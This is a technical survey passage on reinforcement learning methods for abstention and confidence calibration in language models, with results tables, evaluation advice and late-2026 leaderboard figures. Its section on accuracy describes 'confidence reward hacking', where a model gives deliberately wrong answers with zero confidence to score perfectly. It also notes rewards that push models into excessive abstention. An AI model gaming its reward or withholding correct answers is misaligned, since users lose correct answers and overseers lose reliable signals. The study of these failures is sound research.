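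GracefulRL also avoids the loss of signal that He and colleagues identified, because it does not divide by the standard deviation. In a group of six wrong answers and two abstentions, with the smoothing constant set to 1, each abstention has an advantage of c/4. This is 0.05 at c = 0.2 and 0.20 at c = 0.8, so the instructions lead to different updates even though the group has only two outcomes. The difference is much smaller than in RLEC at b = 0, but the model still learned to follow the instructions, possibly because it had to tell apart only five sentences instead of about ninety similar numbers. GracefulRL's objective also differs from RLEC's, and no experiment has compared words with numbers while keeping the rest of the training the same.

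A verbal instruction is easier for most people to write than a probability, but it is less precise. A user who needs 90% accuracy cannot tell which sentence will provide it, or whether any will. The tests also used the same five sentences as the training, so they don't show how the model would respond to a new phrase such as "only answer if you would bet your job on it". He and colleagues did test targets the model had not seen, between 0.90 and 0.95.

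GracefulRL's most careful prompt sentence corresponds to a break-even confidence of 0.8, but at most two-thirds of the answers the model gave with it on AIME were right. The 4B RLEC model, which started from the same base model, seems to have met every target up to 0.8 on AIME, if its whole shortfall there came from abstaining on every question at 0.9. The comparison is loose, because RLEC's figure covers only the 2024 competition and GracefulRL's covers three years. Still, it is consistent with their objectives. The best policy under GracefulRL's objective still attempts some questions below the break-even confidence, while the best policy under RLEC's abstains on all of them.

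## Rewarding an honest confidence score instead of an abstention

A model that follows a confidence target has to estimate its chance of being right and then act on that estimate. A developer can separate these two steps. The model answers every question and states a probability p that its answer is correct, and a rule outside the model withholds the answer if p is below a cut-off t. Training then only has to make p honest, meaning equal to q, the answer's actual chance of being correct. Wu and colleagues adopted this design after their model failed to follow targets stated in the prompt.

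### From a reward for abstaining to a reward for confidence

Wu and colleagues derive the reward by applying the outside rule at every possible cut-off and averaging the results. At a cut-off of t, they start from the rewards used for a confidence target, which are 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. To keep the penalty finite, they multiply all three by 2(1 − t) and add 2t − 1. The rewards become 1, 2t − 1 and −1, respectively.

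The rule releases an answer with confidence p at every cut-off up to p and withholds it at every cut-off above p. If all cut-offs from 0 to 1 are equally likely, the withheld part contributes the integral of 2t − 1 from p to 1, which is p − p². The average rewards are therefore

- correct answer: p + (p − p²) = 2p − p²
- wrong answer: −p + (p − p²) = −p²

An answer with probability q of being correct earns q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² on average, which simplifies to q² − (p − q)². This is highest when p equals q. A reward with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The table shows the case q = 0.7.

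| Stated confidence p | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong | Average reward at q = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.40 |

An honest model earns q² on average, so it still gains by being right more often.

The same reward equals the answer's correctness (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) minus the squared difference between p and that value. The squared difference is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts.

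Other ways of averaging give other scoring rules. *BAS* (2026), a method for evaluating confidence scores, omits the rescaling. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) shows that a correct answer with stated confidence p then scores p, and a wrong one scores p + ln(1 − p). A single wrong answer given with near-certainty can therefore outweigh all the other answers.

### Why accuracy needs its own reward

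A scoring rule alone can teach a model to be wrong on purpose. Under the Brier score, an honest model whose answer is correct with probability q loses q(1 − q) on average. This loss is zero when q is 1 or 0, so a model can get a perfect score by writing nonsense and stating a confidence of 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking. They prove that a model never gains by doing this under a reward built by averaging over cut-offs, as above, however the designer weights the cut-offs.

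They also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with rewards that allow it and with rewards that don't. The table gives the model's accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with two source paragraphs removed at random from each question.

| Reward | Average reward of an honest model | A deliberate error pays if | Correct on easy / medium / hard questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | q | never | 62.7 / 42.5 / 21.0 |
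| Correctness minus Brier score | q² | never | 63.2 / 41.8 / 20.3 |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 2q² − q | q is below 0.5 | 53.0 / 23.2 / 9.6 |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | q + q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q) | q is below 0.65 | 20.2 / 6.2 / 2.0 |
| Brier score only | −q(1 − q) | q is below 1 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

As the formulas predict, the harmful combinations remove the largest share of achievable accuracy on hard questions. The size of the effect depends on the data. Doubling the weight of the Brier score hardly changed accuracy on one set of mathematics problems but reduced it to almost zero on another. The unscaled reward from *BAS* lacks the harmful incentive, but it still lowered accuracy on easy problems in the second set from 53% to 33%.

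### RLCR: calibration at almost no cost in accuracy

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) introduced reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), in which the reward is correctness minus the Brier score of the model's stated confidence. They proved that a model maximises this reward by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating the true probability that it is correct.

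The model was Qwen2.5-7B, trained with a modified form of GRPO. It was prompted to reason about the question, answer it, analyse its own uncertainty and state a confidence. One training set contained 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions came with both relevant paragraphs, a third with one and a third with neither, so the model had to detect missing evidence. The other training set contained 15,000 problems from Big-Math.

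The results report calibration error and AUROC. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. The mathematics columns are averages over three sets of problems.

| Training | HotpotQA: correct (%) | Calibration error | AUROC | Mathematics: correct (%) | Calibration error | AUROC |
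|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 56.1 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Binary reward | 63.0 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 72.9 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Binary reward, with a second model that rates confidence | 63.0 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 72.9 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| RLCR | 62.1 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 72.7 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| RLCR after supervised examples | – | – | – | 72.2 | 0.08 | 0.78 |

RLCR removed most of the calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. On mathematics, it separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the second model, unless Damani and colleagues first trained it on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis. That extra training lowered its accuracy on other subjects.

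Most of the improvement came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues told the trained model to skip the written analysis of its uncertainty, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long. Adding the analysis to the model trained with a binary reward lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

They also checked whether the scores were consistent with one another. If a model gives several different answers to a question and only one can be right, the confidence scores for those answers should add up to no more than 1. On HotpotQA the totals were close to 1, but on unfamiliar question sets they were often above 1.

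### Rewarding Doubt: training only the confidence

Another way to prevent deliberate errors is to train only the confidence score, not the answer. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) has the model answer first, then treats the answer as fixed and rewards only the tokens that state the confidence, a whole number from 0 to 10. The reward never reinforces the choice of answer, so the method is largely unaffected by Damani and colleagues' objection that rewarding only calibration can teach a model to give wrong answers on purpose.

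The reward is the logarithmic score, which is ln p for a correct answer and ln(1 − p) for a wrong one, where p is the model's stated confidence, kept slightly away from 0 and 1. It penalizes overconfidence more severely than the Brier score does. Raising the confidence in a wrong answer from 0.9 to 0.99 doubles the logarithmic penalty, from 2.3 to 4.6, but raises the Brier penalty only from 0.81 to 0.98.

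After training on TriviaQA, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's calibration error fell from 0.35 to 0.02 and its AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, while its accuracy stayed at 63%. On QAMPARI, whose questions have several correct answers, the calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.08. The method suits a model that is already accurate enough, since it doesn't improve the answers.

### Wu and colleagues' variants

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on competition mathematics with the reward derived above, and compared it with two other sources of confidence.

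- **Extreme-weighted cut-offs.** Instead of treating all cut-offs as equally likely, this variant gives more weight to those near 0 and 1, in proportion to 1/(t(1 − t)). The result is a logarithmic score with a bonus for correctness. They limit it to a range just inside 0 and 1 so that the penalty stays finite. Tan and colleagues tested almost the same reward and found no sign of deliberate errors.
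- **The critic's value.** The critic is the second model that proximal policy optimization trains alongside the first. With a reward for correctness, its output at the last token is an estimate of q. This costs nothing extra in training, but GRPO has no critic, and the developer has to keep running the critic after training.

They tested the models on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, and asked larger models to state their confidence in the same way. The last column gives the logarithm of the improvement in the ratio of correct to wrong answers released, compared with the ratio when the model answers everything. The numbers of correct and wrong answers are each averaged over all cut-offs before the ratio is calculated.

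| Model | Correct when answering everything (%) | Calibration error | AUROC | Gain from withholding answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, untrained | 29.1 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| – binary reward | 36.1 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| – equally likely cut-offs | 39.5 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| – extreme-weighted cut-offs | 36.4 | 0.17 | 0.85 | 1.10 |
| – critic's value | 38.7 | 0.06 | 0.88 | 1.20 |
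| o4-mini | 52.7 | 0.16 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0 | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.21 |

All three methods kept the accuracy of ordinary training and were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The critic had the lowest calibration error and the largest gain, but it did less well when the subject changed to factual questions. The critic and the method with equally likely cut-offs also came close to behavioural calibration, with accuracy above t for answers released at a cut-off of t and below t for those withheld.

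Wu and colleagues say their gain of 0.806, from a version described below, substantially exceeds GPT-5's 0.207. Each gain is measured from the model's own starting point. If the logarithm is natural, GPT-5 released about 2.6 correct answers for each wrong one, averaged over the cut-offs, compared with 1.5 for the 4-billion-parameter model trained with equally likely cut-offs and 2.1 for the one that used the critic. A user who wants few errors per correct answer would still choose GPT-5. However, the result does show that a small model can learn to rank its own answers better than a much stronger model that has only been asked for its confidence.

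#### Flagging individual claims

Withholding a whole solution is wasteful if only one step is doubtful. Wu and colleagues therefore also trained the model to state a confidence for each step, so an interface could highlight the uncertain ones. The training data recorded only whether the final answer was right, so they had to combine the step confidences into one number before applying the reward.

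Multiplying the step confidences works well for the whole response but poorly for individual steps. Ten steps at 80% each multiply to 11%, which is reasonable for a wrong solution, but 80% may be far too high for the faulty step. If the lowest step confidence is used instead, the model can give the solution 11% only by giving at least one step 11%. With GPT-5 judging each step, this version had an AUROC of 0.79 for individual steps, compared with 0.74 for multiplication and 0.62 for the untrained model. Multiplication had the better overall gain and produced the 0.806 result.

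The critic could not identify the step that caused a contradiction. It predicts whether the final answer will be right, and its value estimate fell only later, when the model flagged the contradiction.

### Calibrated scores that barely separate answers

A low calibration error does not guarantee a useful cut-off, because a well-calibrated model can still give right and wrong answers similar confidence. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, found this pattern in an RLCR model trained on HotpotQA. Its calibration error was 0.05, but its average confidence was 0.45 on questions that every compared method got right and 0.39 on questions that every method got wrong.

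Reinforcement learning for selection reward (RLSR) instead rewards the order of the confidence scores. It sorts 1,536 responses to different questions by confidence and gives each a weight that rises with its rank. It adds the weight to the reward if the answer is correct and subtracts it if the answer is wrong, so the most confident errors get the largest penalties. On HotpotQA, the 10% of answers with the highest confidence were right 66% of the time, compared with 53.5% for RLCR. The calibration error rose to 0.24, so a score of 0.9 no longer means a 90% chance of being right, and a developer has to find the cut-off for abstaining by testing.

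Luo and colleagues did this for medical exam questions, with a target accuracy of 75%. They chose each model's cut-off on 1,272 questions and applied it to 1,273 others. RLSR released 38 answers (3.0%), of which 30 (78.9%) were right, and RLCR released 18 (1.4%), of which 13 (72.2%) were right. These samples are too small to establish a difference in accuracy, but the low coverage shows more clearly that neither model could identify many answers reliable enough to release.

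#### Comparing each score with the others

In *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026) identify a more basic obstacle: the trained models gave only round confidence scores, such as 0.8 and 0.9. If a model gives its highest score to a large group of answers and 6% of them are wrong, no cut-off can bring the error rate down to 5%.

The CARE method pools 384 responses to 12 questions. For each of several permitted error rates, it finds the confidence cut-off that releases the most answers without exceeding that rate. A correct answer is rewarded if its score is above the cut-off and penalized if it is below, and the reverse applies to a wrong answer. The reward or penalty grows with the distance from the cut-off. Two further rewards encourage varied scores. CARE also keeps RLCR's reward, though removing the Brier term made little difference.

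The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B. Average risk is the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage. The last column for each subject is the largest share of questions that the model can answer with at most 5% errors when a confidence cut-off is applied.

| Method | Mathematics: correct (%) | Average risk (%) | Coverage at 5% risk (%) | HotpotQA: correct (%) | Average risk (%) | Coverage at 5% risk (%) |
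|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary reward | 70.3 | 31.0 | 0.0 | 87.7 | 12.3 | 0.0 |
| RLCR | 73.1 | 19.3 | 0.8 | 86.1 | 6.1 | 34.7 |
| Wu and colleagues, extreme-weighted | 71.8 | 17.6 | 0.0 | 81.9 | 7.2 | 0.1 |
| RLSR | 72.7 | 21.7 | 0.0 | 86.6 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| CARE | 73.1 | 12.5 | 42.4 | 87.6 | 4.4 | 74.7 |

The jump in coverage from 0.8% to 42.4% on mathematics exaggerates how much better CARE ranks answers, because coverage at a strict risk limit can drop to zero when many answers share a score. A version with the rewards for varied scores but not the reward based on cut-offs reached 16.3%, with the same average risk as RLCR. So finer scores account for part of the jump, and the cut-off reward improved the ranking itself. With a smaller model, Gemma 4 E2B, CARE reached only 0.7% coverage on mathematics at 5% risk but 37.7% at 10%, where RLCR still had none.

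RLSR did worse than RLCR in these tests, contrary to Luo and colleagues' findings. Rodriguez and Rohrbach adapted RLSR to their own training set-up, so this is not an exact replication, but it is still unsettled whether a pure ranking reward has an advantage.

#### Separating the two rewards

Other work has found a larger loss of accuracy from RLCR than Damani and colleagues did. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proves that for an overconfident model, the update that best raises accuracy conflicts with the one that best improves calibration. This is compatible with Damani and colleagues' theorem, which describes the best final policy, not how training reaches it. The reward formula may also contribute to the loss, because a correct answer earns only 2p more than a wrong one. When p is 0.05, that difference is 0.1, so unless the algorithm rescales the rewards,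 the model learns little from rare successes on hard questions.

Ma and colleagues' method rewards the reasoning tokens for correctness and, separately, the confidence tokens for calibration. The calibration reward also uses the share of correct answers in the group, which is a less noisy estimate of q than a single outcome. On five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-8B matched the accuracy of ordinary GRPO and beat RLCR by 4.3%, while its calibration error fell from 0.44 before training to 0.13. *RL-ARC* (2026) instead extends RLCR by having the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

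### Choosing between a score and a learned abstention

A confidence score lets a developer choose the cut-off for answering after training and change it whenever how harmful an error is changes. It also avoids collapse into total abstention. Che and colleagues identified that the reward and the reference-model penalty can fade together, but this happens only when abstention is one of the model's actions.

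However, the model still answers every time, so a separate component has to hide the low-confidence answers. In an ordinary chat window, the user would see the wrong answer with a low confidence score beside it. Learning to report a score also doesn't teach an agent how to stop safely. Direct comparisons don't settle which approach is better. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* reports an advantage over RLCR in mathematics, while in He and colleagues' comparison the better approach differed by model size.

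For unanswerable questions, Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model should reply "not enough information" with 100% confidence or guess with almost no confidence. The better choice depends on the grader. If the grader accepts "not enough information" as correct, that reply can earn the full reward of 1, and the outside rule will release it. If the grader accepts only a definite answer, the best the model can do is guess and state a confidence of 0. The rule then withholds the guess, but the user never learns that the question left out the dog's weight.

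## Measuring whether a trained model abstains well

Training a model to abstain usually removes some correct answers as well as wrong ones. Whether the model has improved depends on how harmful an error is and on what the developer could have achieved without the training. The checks below cover these two factors first, then the grader and chance.

### Fix the cost of an error before comparing

Which method scores higher can depend on λ, the penalty for an error. At λ = 1, the Llama model that Gao and colleagues trained with KARL scores 26.0 on Natural Questions, and the one trained with a fixed ternary reward scores 23.4. Above λ = 1.5, the fixed-reward model scores higher, and at λ = 3 it scores 0.4 while the KARL model scores −7.4.

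Someone who chooses the penalty after seeing these figures can choose which model wins. A developer should therefore set λ beforehand, based on how much harm a wrong answer would do in the application. A paper that isn't about a particular application can report the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, so that readers can calculate the score with their own penalty. Many papers instead lead with a composite score, which has its own penalty built in.

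**Truthfulness**, the score used in *TruthRL*, fixes λ at 1. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly and 40% incorrectly therefore scores 20 points, the same as one that answers 20% correctly and abstains on the rest.

**Rely** is the score by which Gao and colleagues rank their models. With T, U and F for the shares of correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers, it is

(1 − U)(1 − F) + UT.

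The three shares add up to 1, so this simplifies to 1 − F − U². Because U is squared, each further abstention is penalised more than the last. Turning a small share of wrong answers into abstentions gains 1 − 2U per answer, and turning correct answers into abstentions loses 2U. The break-even confidence is therefore 1 − 2U, so it depends on how often the model abstains.

| Share abstained (U) | Implied break-even confidence | Implied error penalty λ |
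|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 4 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

When a model abstains on more than 50% of questions, its Rely score falls if it replaces a wrong answer with "I don't know". Suppose a model knows the answers to 30 of 100 questions and cannot get the other 70 right. If it answers the 30 and abstains on the rest, its Rely score is 0.51. If it instead answers 20 of those 70 incorrectly and abstains on the other 50, its score rises to 0.55.

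Gao and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Natural Questions show how much this matters. R-Tuning is the supervised method that labels questions by testing the model.

| Training | Correct / wrong / abstained (%) | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 | Rely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 / 44.5 / 32.5 | −21.5 | −110.5 | 44.9 |
| R-Tuning | 9.3 / 3.3 / 87.4 | 6.0 | −0.6 | 20.3 |
| Fixed ternary reward | 11.9 / 5.1 / 83.0 | 6.8 | −3.4 | 26.0 |
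| KARL | 26.3 / 24.2 / 49.5 | 2.1 | −46.3 | 51.3 |

At λ = 3, R-Tuning comes out best of the four and KARL third. Rely puts KARL first and R-Tuning last.

Terven and colleagues define **utility** at threshold t as 1 − t for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −t for a wrong answer. They average it over two thresholds, 0.65 and 0.85, which can conceal a gain at one and a loss at the other. The average is also a weak measure of whether a model follows the threshold in its prompt, because a model that behaves identically at both receives the score it would get at 0.75.

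Abstention F1 measures which questions a model declined but not whether the answers it gave were correct, so it should be reported with an accuracy figure.

### Include policies that need no training

A model that always abstains scores 0 at every penalty. Every trained model in the table above scores below 0 at λ = 3, so a developer for whom that penalty is appropriate should not use any of them on these questions.

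Comparing a trained model only with a weaker one can easily hide the fact that its utility isn't positive. In an early phase, Terven and colleagues trained three models with a binary reward and with a reward that depended on the stated threshold, then tested them on two question sets at thresholds of 0.60 and 0.80. The threshold reward did better in all six comparisons, by 0.13 to 0.45 per question, but the resulting model had positive utility in only one.

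Comparing against the opposite baseline, always answering, tests for unnecessary caution. If a model trained with a binary reward scores higher than the abstaining model at the chosen penalty for wrong answers, the abstentions lost more points by withholding correct answers than they saved by avoiding wrong ones.

#### The F1 score of a model that always abstains

Suppose a share π of the questions warrants abstention. A model that abstains on all of them has a precision of π, because that share of its abstentions is justified, and a recall of 1. Its F1 is

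2 × π × 1 / (π + 1) = 2π/(1 + π).

At π = 0.5, total abstention has an F1 of 0.67. Abstaining at random scores lower. If the model declines a random share r of the questions, precision is still π but recall drops to r, so F1 is 2πr/(π + r), which rises with r. Total abstention therefore has the highest F1 of any policy that ignores the question, and is the baseline a trained model should beat.

The last column below gives the F1 of a reasonably selective model, which abstains on 80% of the questions that warrant it and 20% of the others.

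| Share warranting abstention (π) | F1, always abstaining | F1, selective model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| 30% | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 70% | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The selective model behaves the same way in every row, yet its F1 doubles from the first row to the last, where it still scores lower than a model that always abstains. An F1 score is hard to interpret without the share π. *TIAR* reports average F1 scores of about 72% on AbstentionBench, but a model that always abstained would score 67% if half the questions in each dataset warranted abstention. Reporting separate abstention rates for the two kinds of question avoids this problem, since neither rate depends on π.

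#### A calibrated filter on the untrained model

For the third baseline, the developer leaves the model as it is, has it propose an answer to every question, and then asks it whether the proposed answer is correct. The score z is the model's logit (its raw score for the next token) for "True" minus its logit for "False". A logistic function turns z into a probability, σ(αz + β), with α and β fitted on a few hundred questions whose answers are known. The system shows the answer if this probability is above t and otherwise replies "I don't know".

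The fitting step moves all the scores along the same curve, so it cannot improve their order, but it does determine which answers clear the threshold. With Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Terven and colleagues' filter without fitting released 71.0% of answers, of which 35.7% were wrong, and had negative utility. After fitting on 500 questions, it released 20.2%, of which 23.0% were wrong, and had positive utility. Reinforcement learning is worth the extra training only if it does better than the fitted filter.

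### Test the cheaper alternatives

Terven and colleagues made this comparison in October 2026 and added a learned filter. They trained everything on TriviaQA and tested it on 2,000 other TriviaQA questions and on 500 from NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions without source documents. They tested at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, while the reinforcement learning runs used only 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 in training.

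The learned selector is a small add-on to the original Qwen3-14B that predicts whether an answer is correct, given only the question and the answer. It learned from 8,000 examples, made up of the original model's four answers to each of 2,000 training questions. Its scores were then calibrated on a separate 500 questions. The selector decides whether to show an answer but never changes it.

The reinforcement runs trained the model itself to answer or to reply "IDK", using the utility above as the reward and subtracting the average reward of the other responses in the group, without dividing by the standard deviation. There were four set-ups with three random seeds each, making twelve runs:

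- **A** split the eight responses to a prompt into two comparison groups of four, and gave each question a single threshold.
- **B** compared all eight together.
- **C** did the same but showed each question at all three thresholds.
- **D** used the same prompts as C but always calculated the reward at 0.75, whatever the prompt stated.

The table gives utility per 100 questions, averaged over the two test thresholds and, for trained methods, over the seeds. Selective risk is calculated from the pooled answers at both thresholds.

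| Method | TriviaQA: utility | Coverage (%) | Selective risk (%) | NQ-Open: utility | Coverage (%) | Selective risk (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, threshold in prompt | −14.12 | 79.4 | 42.9 | −27.86 | 57.1 | 74.1 |
| A | −0.94 | 27.5 | 28.7 | −3.81 | 12.8 | 55.6 |
| B | −0.12 | 31.0 | 25.7 | −3.56 | 12.5 | 54.1 |
| C | +0.91 | 27.6 | 22.1 | −2.25 | 10.0 | 48.5 |
| D | −2.67 | 46.3 | 31.0 | −7.69 | 23.4 | 58.5 |
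| Calibrated filter | +2.42 | 20.2 | 23.0 | −3.08 | 10.7 | 63.6 |
| Learned selector | +4.25 | 30.9 | 14.5 | −1.20 | 9.5 | 43.0 |
| Always abstaining | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | – |

On TriviaQA the selector answered about 50% more questions than the calibrated filter, with a much lower error rate. The lower error rate comes from the 0.65 threshold, where both methods answered about 40% of the questions and the selector was wrong on 16.2% of its answers, compared with 23.0% for the filter. The extra answers come from the 0.85 threshold, where the filter answered only two of 2,000 questions and the selector answered 20.9%, with 11.3% of those answers wrong.

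The extra training labels alone do not explain this. When Terven and colleagues refit the old filter's curve on the same 8,000 examples, the filter's results hardly changed. The selector had learned to rank answers better, with a 0.85 chance of scoring a correct answer above a wrong one, compared with 0.78 for the original score.

All four reinforcement set-ups made the model far more cautious than prompting did, which removed most of the loss. But only C had positive utility on TriviaQA, and its utility was still below the calibrated filter's. The trained models also adjusted little to the stated threshold. Terven and colleagues asked 200 of the TriviaQA questions at six thresholds, and the table shows three of them. Each cell gives coverage and selective risk.

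| Threshold | C | Calibrated filter | Learned selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 29.8% / 26.8% | 46.5% / 22.6% | 45.7% / 16.1% |
| 0.75 | 30.3% / 27.5% | 23.5% / 17.0% | 33.5% / 10.9% |
| 0.90 | 26.5% / 23.9% | 0% / – | 10.3% / 1.6% |

On the full test, raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage by 2.0 points in C and 2.2 points in D. D's reward never depended on the threshold, so these small drops may have come from the wording of the prompt.

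#### Why this does not refute larger training runs

Each reinforcement run used 504 questions and 252 updates, with responses of at most 32 tokens and no written reasoning. Terven and colleagues planned to use 1,008 questions but halved the number when a timing test projected 89 hours of work, above their target of 80. The twelve runs took a total of under 24 hours on one machine. Training by He and colleagues used 30,000 questions and more than twice as many updates.

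The selector was also trained on about four times as many questions as were used in each reinforcement learning run, so the comparison was unequal. The reward was based on exact matches to a list of accepted answers, and a grader that strict can push a model to abstain, as it did in *TruthRL*.

Terven and colleagues point to a further difficulty with the reward. If all eight responses to a question are attempts, a higher threshold lowers every reward by the same amount, and subtracting the group's average cancels the change. Only groups that mix attempts with abstentions carry information about the threshold. We can't tell from the experiment whether longer training would supply enough of them, but the results do give a developer with a small budget good reason to try a selector first. The three selectors took 1.9 hours to train, plus 1.8 hours to prepare the shared candidate answers. However,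 a system that uses a selector has to run a scoring step after every answer.

#### The result on NQ-Open

On the main NQ-Open test, every method did worse than always abstaining. The selector came closest, but at a threshold of 0.65, where an error rate above 35% loses utility, 45.7% of the answers it released were wrong. In the smaller test of 200 questions, the selector's utility was +0.13 per 100 questions at a threshold of 0.60 and negative at the five higher thresholds.

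Terven and colleagues calibrated both filters on TriviaQA and did not refit them for NQ-Open. The selector still ranked NQ-Open answers fairly well, putting a correct one above a wrong one 79% of the time, compared with 65% for the original score. This ranking did not prevent a loss when the probabilities came from easier questions. Refitting on a few hundred NQ-Open questions might have raised the utility to zero or slightly above, but nobody has tested this.

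### Audit the grader

All of these figures depend on the program that grades the answers. Terven and colleagues checked their exact-match grader by reviewing 150 responses. The review confirmed all 64 responses the grader had marked correct and all 24 it had marked as abstentions. Of the 62 it had marked as errors, 40 were correct, 19 were wrong and three were unclear.

The sample deliberately covered different patterns of disagreement between the filters, so the two-thirds figure can't be applied to all recorded errors. The review is also limited because ChatGPT proposed the labels and a single person checked them with the accepted answers in view. But it shows that the grading mistakes were correct answers marked as wrong. This matters for abstention because each such mistake lowers the score by 1 + λ, which is 2 points at λ = 1 and 10 points at λ = 9.

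Correcting the reviewed responses barely changed the selector's lead over the calibrated filter on TriviaQA, which went from 1.83 to 1.80 per 100 questions. On NQ-Open, the selector's utility rose from −1.20 to −0.40, with a 95% interval from −1.52 to 0.64. The selector may therefore have matched or slightly beaten total abstention there, and the uncorrected responses could change the figure again.

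A language model is a more flexible grader, but it needs the same check. *TIAR* used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to grade its tests, and cites a validation in which human annotators found this judge right 82.3% of the time. A judge with that error rate can't support conclusions about differences of a few tenths of a point between two methods unless its errors affect both equally. Terven and colleagues tried a local language model as judge in their earlier phase. It agreed with the expected verdict on 44 of 56 difficult cases (79%), short of the 90% they had required, and they did not adopt it.

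An audit is most useful for answers that some methods release and others withhold, since answers that every method treats the same way don't affect the comparison. The reviewer should not know which method produced a response. Terven and colleagues followed both practices.

### Repeat the training with different seeds

Reinforcement learning samples its own training data, so two runs of the same recipe can produce very different results. The next table shows the difference in TriviaQA utility per 100 questions for each of Terven and colleagues' three seeds.

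| Comparison | Seed 17 | Seed 29 | Seed 43 | Mean | 99% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger comparison group (B − A) | −1.95 | +1.50 | +2.93 | +0.83 | −2.33 to +3.43 |
| All thresholds for each question (C − B) | +5.06 | +0.04 | −2.01 | +1.03 | −2.45 to +5.72 |
| Reward follows the threshold (C − D) | +5.10 | +7.47 | −1.85 | +3.58 | −2.24 to +8.42 |
| Selector − calibrated filter | +1.89 | +1.96 | +1.64 | +1.83 | +1.04 to +2.59 |

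Making the reward follow the threshold would have appeared to help four times as much as the selector if only seed 29 had been run, and to do harm if only seed 43 had been run. The selector's gain is smaller than the average gain from that change, but it is nearly the same for every seed, which makes it much better evidence. The intervals come from resampling both the questions and the seeds, but three seeds are still few. Many other results on abstention, including *TIAR*'s, rest on a single run.

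The number of answers released matters as well as the number of questions asked. At a threshold of 0.85, the calibrated filter had a selective risk of 0% on TriviaQA, where it released two answers, and 100% on NQ-Open, where it released one.

### Where leading models stood in late 2026

The most closely followed public test that penalises wrong answers is AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating et al., 2025) introduced it with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, so it ranges from −100 to 100 and sets λ at 1. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the question set with version 1.1, dropping questions that had become too easy or were already public and revising faulty ones, so scores from the two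 versions are not comparable. The new version has 3,000 questions, and each model answers them once (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking*).

The test also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including abstentions and partial answers. This differs from selective risk and estimates how often a model guesses when it doesn't know. A model that always abstained would have a perfect rate of 0%.

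Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The difference implies that about 12% of its responses were wrong. Its selective risk was therefore about 13%, but its hallucination rate was about 57%, meaning that it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining on more than half of the questions it didn't get right. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November, is second in accuracy. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 59% for Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

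Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, at 4% each. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third at 8%. Its place near the top suggests that this ranking rewards willingness to abstain much more than knowledge.

A September comparison on the older questions shows that models with opposite habits can get nearly the same net score. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports net scores of 42 for Argon, which was then open only to selected users, and 43 for GPT-6 Astra. Subtracting net score from accuracy gives the wrong answers below, and the other two scores are calculated from them.

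| Model | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 8 | 46 | 42 | 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63 | 20 | 53 | 43 | 3 |

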